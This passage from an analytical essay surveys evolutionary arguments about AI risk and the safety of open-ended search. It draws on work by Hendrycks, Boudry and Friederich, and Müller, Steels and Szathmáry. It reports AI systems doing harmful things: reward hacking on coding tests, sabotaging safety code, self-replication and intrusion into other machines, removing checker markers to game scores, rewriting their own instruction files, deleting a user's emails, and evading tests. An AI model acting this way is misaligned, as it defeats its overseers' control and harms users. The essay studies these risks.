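Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the connections that produce a network's decisions, example after example. On this view, training a network is more like a person's learning than like evolution. People's indifference to their genetic fitness is then weak evidence about AI, because no human brain was ever trained on genetic fitness. Developers can also notice a network's bad habit and train against it, whereas evolution could not prepare people for contraception before it existed.

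The objection is right about the difference, and it weakens any estimate of the probability of disaster based on human history, but it doesn't remove the problem in the third step. If two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training example, they produce the same error, so the gradient doesn't favour the one the developers meant. The comparison with a child isn't entirely reassuring either, because parents who reward honesty sometimes raise an honest person and sometimes one who is good at not getting caught.

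Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 without using evolution. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles but had learned the wrong goal. Putting the coin in varied places during training largely fixed this, which supports the critics' point about correction. However, the researchers had to know which two goals the agent might confuse.

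In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a more worrying case in language models. A model learned to cheat on the tests that determined its reward for writing programs. It then misbehaved in other situations too, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

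The reward was the same in both versions, so, as Hubinger and colleagues had argued, the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. The result also gives the critics some support, because a one-sentence explanation of how to interpret the reward changed the outcome, and evolution cannot give an organism a comparable explanation.

Self-modifying systems bring the problem closer to Yudkowsky's chess example. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined language-model agents that updated their own parameters, stored memories of past tasks, made and reused tools, or revised their workflows. It found risks in all four kinds of change, even in agents built on the best models of the time. In one kind of failure, an agent adopted attractive but insecure code as a tool and then leaked data. Only parameter updates change the network itself, so safety can decline without gradient descent or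 genes. An agent that keeps whatever helps with its tasks can lose a safeguard that the tasks don't measure.

### Competition among AI systems

The second argument from evolution concerns populations of AI systems and is much older than artificial life research. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world.

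In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. Minds that devote all their resources to growth would outnumber those that spend time on friendship or art. A lineage that grows 1% faster per generation than another of the same initial size would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 generations. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialized modules until the economy is efficient but nobody in it is conscious.

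This outcome can arise without malice or any error in programming the first minds. Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy was worldwide coordination to change what makes a lineage succeed, for example by taxing activities that nobody values for their own sake. His argument draws on evolutionary theory and economics.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the idea to nearer competition between companies and armies in 2023. He relied on three conditions for natural selection set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. For AI they amount to the following:

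- Variation: AI systems differ from one another.
- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers build on old models and imitate their rivals.
- Differences in fitness: people copy and use some systems more than others.

Hendrycks argued that AI development meets all three conditions and that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Companies that gave their systems more autonomy and weaker moral constraints would beat more cautious rivals, and the most successful systems would deceive people and seek power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expressed a similar fear in interviews recorded between 2016 and 2019.

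The conditions are easy to satisfy, but they don't determine which traits will spread. The biologist George Price's equation for the change in the average value of a trait makes this clear:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. The last term covers changes between parents and offspring.

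Suppose half the AI systems are selfish (z = 1), half are not (z = 0), and copying is exact. If users make three copies of each unselfish system and one of each selfish one, the mean number of copies (w̄) is 2 and the covariance between copies and selfishness is −0.5. The average of z therefore changes by −0.25, and the selfish share falls from 50% to 25%. If the copying rates are reversed, the share rises to 75%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so Hendrycks's conclusion depends on his claims about which traits competition favors, which biology alone cannot establish.

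### Breeding or natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that the effects of selection depend on who controls reproduction. This is their main criticism of Hendrycks. They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has made many dogs meek and obedient because aggressive dogs often die or never breed. They consider an animal domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and say it "goes feral" if it regains that choice.

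By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 did not arise from varied copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Engineers understand some of what they change, make large changes at once, and borrow ideas from other companies, while animals mostly evolve through small changes along separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which processes can be more or less Darwinian, and place AI development far from the standard cases of Darwinian evolution.

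Boudry and Friederich argue that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people breed some dogs to fight and an army could likewise breed lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without supervision for many generations would probably evolve a drive to survive and dominate.

Hendrycks might reply that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and countries competed. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than aviation or nuclear power, and that its developers understand much less about how it works. Plant breeders once understood similarly little about their plants, and some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous.

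The comparison with aviation is weakest when the person who buys an AI system is not the one it harms. Airline passengers risk their own lives and can choose another airline. A company whose AI agent misleads other people may gain from it, at least until somebody finds out. Regulation and liability can make the company pay for the harm, so the comparison is better support for strong rules than for a prediction that the market will keep AI safe.

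Boudry and Friederich also consider AI that hides selfish aims from its breeders. They reply that this argument is circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to do this. Their reply works against claims of deliberate scheming but fails as a general claim about selection, because Ofria's organisms evolved to look slow in his test without having any aim to protect. The similar risk for commercial AI is a trait that developers test for and remove but users reward after release.

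### Evolvable AI

In 2026 researchers again brought artificial life into the argument. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper draws on biology and, in the words of its abstract, "decades of digital evolution experiments". It discusses Tierra as an example of evolution without a human breeder. Steels already had ties to artificial life, having edited the 1995 book *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence* with Rodney Brooks. Szathmáry had written a well-known book on major transitions in evolution with John Maynard Smith, artificial life's best-known critic.

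Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI. They think current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry correctly replies that this system's agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

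Boudry quotes and answers several of their other arguments:

| Müller and colleagues | Boudry |
|---|---|
| Breeders select animals for traits such as coat colour, but will select AI for intelligence, which closes the gap that lets people stay in control | Chess programs far surpass people and are no harder to control |
| With openly available models, thousands of people shape what spreads, which is more like ecology than farming | Thousands of independent farmers also bred dogs and crops, in many different directions |
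| Imperfect attempts to control evolving AI will favour whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria | This would happen to feral AI, but defenders would adapt too, as they have with computer viruses |

Chess programs are a poor test of the first argument because they can only choose moves, and skill at that gives them no means of escaping control. Boudry's second answer is stronger, since people with different tastes are still breeders. But they may all reward the same trait, such as the ability to hold a user's attention.

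The third exchange does not settle how large the defenders' advantage would be. Levy had pointed out the same kind of selection when he described Ray's original plan for Tierra. Computer viruses have caused no catastrophe so far, but most are exact copies or carry changes planned by a programmer, so we can learn little from them about defending against programs that can invent new methods of attack.

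Müller and colleagues also expect AI to improve much faster than organisms do. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Farmer and Belin made the same forecast in 1990. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* uses a similar point against Yudkowsky, who in 2007 described evolution as very slow. He used the formula 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population and s is the gene's advantage, to calculate that a gene with a 3% advantage would take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The formula describes a gene passing from parent to child, but software can spread to systems that are not its offspring, and a learning system can write new code for a purpose, so the formula gives no lower limit on how long a change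 takes to spread in AI.

### Can AI systems reproduce by themselves?

In July 2026 the journal published a letter from Boudry and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complicated AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. They also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other machines to make unauthorized copies. They agree that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

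The copying experiments weaken Boudry and Friederich's argument for calm, which depends on people controlling reproduction. Some systems can now copy themselves, so that control rests partly on security measures. But selection also requires variation, which exact copies lack, and a feral system would need computers to run on for many generations. Agents that rewrite their own code, as those of the Darwin Gödel Machine do, could supply the variation.

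In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that today's systems have no stake in their own survival. A moth's deceptive wing pattern exists because it helped the moth's ancestors reproduce, whereas a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training methods, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Boudry concludes that language models don't want anything and will wait forever if nobody gives them a task.

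Boudry's argument is a good reason not to expect animal instincts in a language model, but it is less reassuring about what a model does once it has a task. OpenAI's agents did not need a survival instinct to break into another company's systems during their evaluation. Training can also directly reinforce a misleading answer if it fools the people or programs that grade it, even though the answer does not help the model reproduce. The argument therefore counts against the route to dangerous AI that Hendrycks describes, but has little bearing on the one that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

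Both sides would ban self-replicating AI agents from the wild, but they disagree about how close such agents are, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines it with measurable thresholds.

### What mathematical models add

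Two recent models replace analogies with explicit assumptions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors. In this model, a system's long-term success depends less on how many copies it makes than on how well its descendants design their own successors. Suppose one design produces three successors and every later member of its line produces only one, while another design and all its descendants produce two each. In the tenth generation, the first line has three members and the second has 1,024.

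In this model, fitness need not rise over time, and it can fall towards zero if systems design bad successors. Fitness reaches its maximum if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself, which preserves a good design. If both real usefulness and deception help a system to reproduce, both evolve. This is a problem for Boudry and Friederich's breeders, who would be rewarding deception along with the service they wanted.

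Under the model's proposal, reproduction would depend on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of flattering a human judge, but digital evolution has a long record of exploiting automatic tests too.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the accuracy of human judgement as a probability, s. Each AI instance can spend its resources on replication or on a service to people. The probability that people reward an instance is s if it serves them and 1 − s if it spends on replication, where s lies between ½ and 1. People cannot tell the two apart when s is ½, and they never make a mistake when it is 1. If the reward is worth 10 units and s is 0.6, an instance receives an average of 6 units for serving people and 4 for replicating. Service is then the better choice only if it uses less than 2 units. If s is 0.9, service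 is better whenever it uses less than 8.

In these terms, Hendrycks expects s to be low or good behaviour to be a large disadvantage, and Boudry and Friederich expect the opposite. Under the model's assumption of 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation today, people would have little time to correct a mistaken estimate.

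## Whether open-ended search can be made safe

Most of the safety arguments that drew on evolution came from people outside artificial life, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) wrote *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* from inside the field. They did the research at Uber, where Clune and Lehman had helped build POET. They considered open-ended search, meaning any algorithm, evolutionary or not, that is meant to keep producing novelty without a fixed end point. They pointed out that artificial life researchers had for years studied whether such systems are predictable without calling it safety, citing Taylor and Hallam's repeated runs of Cosmos as an example.

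Hughes and colleagues later cited the paper for the risks of open-ended systems, as did Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. The cited paper also appears in the reference list of *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026).

### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues separate what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. To show how these can come apart, they treat biological evolution as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence:

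| Level | Meaning | Evolution as an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants, including the absence of harm | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the algorithm rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the agent pursues | Food, sex and other human desires |

Organisms can survive and reproduce without intelligence, and most of those that do, such as bacteria and grasses, have none. Human desires also differ from the incentive to survive and reproduce that produced them. Hunger kept people's ancestors alive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. This mismatch between desires and incentive is inner misalignment, and it can occur even when the designer has chosen the reward well.

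In ordinary training, the algorithm rewards something close to what the designer wants. For example, a developer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. The designer of an open-ended search usually can't reward the desired result directly, because the search is meant to find things that nobody knows how to specify. Instead, the designer sets up conditions that might encourage invention and hopes that some of the results will be useful.

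Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy or deciding how to allocate research funds. A regulator who changes a tax knows the new rate but not which businesses will close as a result. Mistakes are also harder to diagnose, because a disappointing run may result from bad incentives, bad luck or too little time.

### Agents that outgrow their incentives

AI safety researchers usually treat a difference between the reward and the agent's goal as a fault. In their standard thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns the planet into paperclips, even though it could understand that the goal is trivial. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

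Ecoffet and colleagues thought such a machine was possible, but noted that humans had turned out differently. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people then used it to question their own desires, invent birth control and build institutions that pursue justice and other ends. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would discard most of what people find worthwhile. The researchers argued that when the reward is only a crude stand-in for what the designer wants, it may be desirable for agents to "transcend" it.

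The obvious objection is that nothing ensures the new goals are any better. Human evolution looks like a success partly because humans judge it by human values. People have reasoned their way to cruelty as well as to justice. They may not have left their inherited motives behind at all, because the sympathy and sense of fairness they use to criticise their other desires probably evolved too, in groups whose members depended on one another. Agents from a simulated world in which cooperation never brought an advantage might reason just as well but have no such motives to reason from.

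Ecoffet and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They wrote that the answer may depend on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, because capable agents might then reach the same moral conclusions as people. But an agent could know what is right and not care about it. They also proposed studying how human morality evolved and which selection pressures favour friendly behaviour. Their argument is a good reason not to want an agent devoted to a crude reward, but without that knowledge it does little to justify trusting an agent that has abandoned one.

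### Forking a run

One proposed experiment measures how much chance determines the outcome of a search. The experimenter runs the search for a while, copies its complete state, and continues each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up alike, the outcome was already largely settled at the time of copying.

In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) have since done this in detail for a simple system. They adapted the method from laboratory studies of bacteria, which had also inspired Ecoffet and colleagues. Their programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations evolved a perfect solution within 200 generations. Ferguson and Lalejini restarted each of those three 100 times from every generation before the solution appeared.

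In one population, the share of restarts that succeeded jumped from 1% to 40% between generations 38 and 39. The best program's score did not change, and the solution appeared only at generation 75. In another population, the share rose from 5% to 62% while the best score rose one percentage point.

Someone monitoring a search for safety can therefore miss the moment when an outcome becomes likely if they watch only the scores. Forking reveals that moment, but it required nearly 37,000 restarts for the three populations, and the experimenter has to know which outcome to look for. The method also cannot warn anyone during a run because, as Ferguson and Lalejini point out, measuring the chances takes longer than letting the run finish. Their programs had a fixed task, so it is unknown whether an open-ended search would show such sharp turning points.

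### Steering by incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues also asked whether a designer could steer a search by changing what it rewards. They proposed training a controller that receives an exact statement of the designer's goal and sets the incentives in an artificial world. The controller would learn from how well the resulting agents met the goal. This would test whether steering is possible when the goal is known, but it leaves out the hard problem of stating the goal.

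Singh and colleagues had done something similar on a small scale in 2009, when they tested 3,240 reward rules and found that penalising thirst made agents eat more. They could try every rule because each trial was one short simulated life. In an open-ended world, each trial is a whole evolutionary run, and the same incentives can lead to different results. Taylor and Hallam recommended nine runs per setting, so testing 3,240 rules would take 29,160 runs.

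Sheth and colleagues argue that incentives that work early on can stop working later, because an open-ended system changes both its agents and their surroundings. A controller would therefore have to keep adjusting the incentives without waiting to see how each adjustment turned out.

### Selection by people

A designer who cannot write down the goal might still recognise good results. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested letting people choose which candidates reproduce, change the incentives during a run, or stop a dangerous agent. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley had already combined human choices with novelty search in 2014 and found that the choices made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether human choices could also make the results safer.

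The main difficulty is the number of candidates people would have to judge. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. Someone who judged one candidate every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 347 days to judge that many. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore proposed training a model on people's preferences and letting it do most of the choosing.

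Researchers have since proposed models that estimate what people would find interesting. Sheth and colleagues warn that these models may not share human values, and that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them. They recommend layered supervision, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to more capable ones. If the monitor flagged 1% of a million candidates, one person could judge those in about three and a half days. But nobody would look at the rest, and a search with a million attempts has many chances to find something the monitor overlooks.

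### Finding good designs without trying harmful ones

Some designs are dangerous even to test, such as a robot controller that makes the robot damage itself. Ecoffet and colleagues asked how a search could find the designs people want without evaluating the harmful ones. They suggested a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. The experimenter would list wanted and unwanted kinds, and the search would have to find excellent examples of the wanted kinds without discovering any unwanted ones.

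In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea without citing the proposal. Their program learns a model that predicts how a machine will respond to each action. Before every move, it uses MAP-Elites to evolve small controllers inside the model, breeding only from those predicted to stay out of a forbidden region. It then carries out the best controller's first action on the machine, which was simulated in these tests.

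| Task | Version of MAP-Elites | Time in forbidden region | Average reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Swinging up a pendulum | Ordinary | 3.0% | −2.53 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Safe | 0.6% | −2.20 |
| Raising a two-part pendulum | Ordinary | 25.6% | 2.12 |
| Raising a two-part pendulum | Safe | 1.1% | 1.64 |

In the second task, the reward was the height of the pendulum's tip, and the forbidden region was everything above a certain height, so avoiding it necessarily reduced the reward. The safe version cut the time in the forbidden region from about 51 of each trial's 200 steps to two. In the first task, the safe version earned more reward, probably because the forbidden region blocked one of the two ways up and left less to search. Its safety advantage in that task is less certain because results varied widely between runs.

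The method depends on accurate predictions, and in the second task it broke the rule more often early in training, when the model had little data to train on. Paolo and colleagues also knew exactly which region was forbidden, but a search that keeps producing new kinds of thing will produce some that are not on any list of what is forbidden.

Testing inside a model protects a robot, but it does not help when the design itself is the danger. Sheth and colleagues give the example of an automated scientist whose discoveries make dangerous biological agents possible. Finding such a design is harmful even in simulation. The benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed is stricter because it counts the discovery itself as a failure.

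### Tame foxes, killer bees and cane toads

People have been trying to steer biological evolution for thousands of years, with mixed results. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders turned wolves into dogs, and that foxes became tame after only 30 generations of selection. In the fox experiment, which began in the Soviet Union in 1959, researchers tested how each animal reacted to people and bred only the tamest. They were able to reshape an animal that had not evolved to suit people.

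Interventions in whole ecologies have often gone wrong. Australians released cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did not control the beetles, but they multiplied and poisoned native predators. "Killer bees" came from an attempt in Brazil to increase honey production by breeding with African bees. Swarms escaped in 1957, interbred with local bees and spread through much of the Americas.

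The fox breeders decided which animals reproduced, could see the trait they wanted, and could correct their mistakes in every generation. The people who released the toads had none of these advantages. The bees are the most instructive case because their keepers, like the fox breeders, controlled reproduction at first, but lost that control when swarms escaped and could not regain it.

Even successful breeding has side effects. The tame foxes developed floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. These changes were harmless and easy to see, but a side effect in an AI system might be harmful and hard to detect. Tameness was also easy to check, because the foxes lived among the people who tested them. Ofria tested his organisms in a separate environment from the one they lived in, which made it possible for them to evade the test.

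Several proposals try to keep the reproduction of evolving machines under human control, as it was with the foxes. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on ethics, suggests that robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people could test each new robot before release and shut down production in an emergency. Müller and colleagues propose restricting the replication of evolvable AI and treating variants of a model like genetic material. They want human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The bees show why they want such strict control. Their demand is harder to meet than the one in *Robot Evolution*, because a program can reproduce on any computer that will run it, while a robot needs a factory.

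### Safety that wears off

Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on a single certification of an open-ended system. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which such a system always eventually produces something harder to predict than its earlier products. Testing its current products may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

The unpredictability of open-ended systems is a good reason not to rely on a single test, but it does not by itself make them dangerous. A program that invented new Go strategies forever would count as open-ended and could still do nothing except place stones on a board. Containment like Tierra's does not require anyone to foresee what a system will produce, though it becomes less useful once people want to use the results outside the contained environment.

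The most direct evidence that agents can become less safe over time comes from agents that store lessons from past work. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent went through three rounds of programming tasks and summarised the strategies that had worked. Before the tasks, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its prompt and the underlying language model unchanged, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

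Other agents learned to score well in ways that harmed the user. A customer service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds that nobody had requested. Leading models made similar choices in more than 60% of cases when given records from several lines of work.

*SEABench* (2026) criticises this research for comparing agents before and after they evolved without showing that the evolution caused the failures. A long prompt full of coding advice might make a model less likely to refuse, whether or not evolution produced the prompt. The benchmark is meant to trace individual failures to particular changes in an agent.

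Sheth and colleagues also describe incidents outside the laboratory. An agent running on the OpenClaw software started deleting a user's emails after the software condensed the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent was conducting an open-ended search, but the second altered the guidance that was supposed to control it, as self-improving agents normally do.

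The Darwin Gödel Machine team took precautions against this. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change to the agents' code. From the record, they could see how one agent had gamed its score by removing the markers that a checker relied on. Such records are useful as long as people can understand the changes. Ecoffet and colleagues expected open-ended search to produce new kinds of neural network that existing tools could not explain, and they called for methods to interpret unfamiliar networks automatically.

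Sheth and colleagues want researchers to address the risks before anyone deploys open-ended agents widely. They describe a trade-off in which a system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety at once, and they would accept less safety in games or art than in medicine. The trade-off is plausible, but they do not prove it or measure how steep it is. Hughes and colleagues, who favour building open-ended systems, reply in effect that safety research cannot all be done first, because the solutions may depend on how the systems work. They want safety research and system development to advance together, and regard solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

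The two positions are compatible because they apply to different safeguards. Engineers can build isolation and control over copying before they know what a search will produce, as Ray did. But they can only learn whether incentives or human choices steer a search by running one, and Ecoffet and colleagues recommended doing that in small artificial worlds, while mistakes still do little harm.
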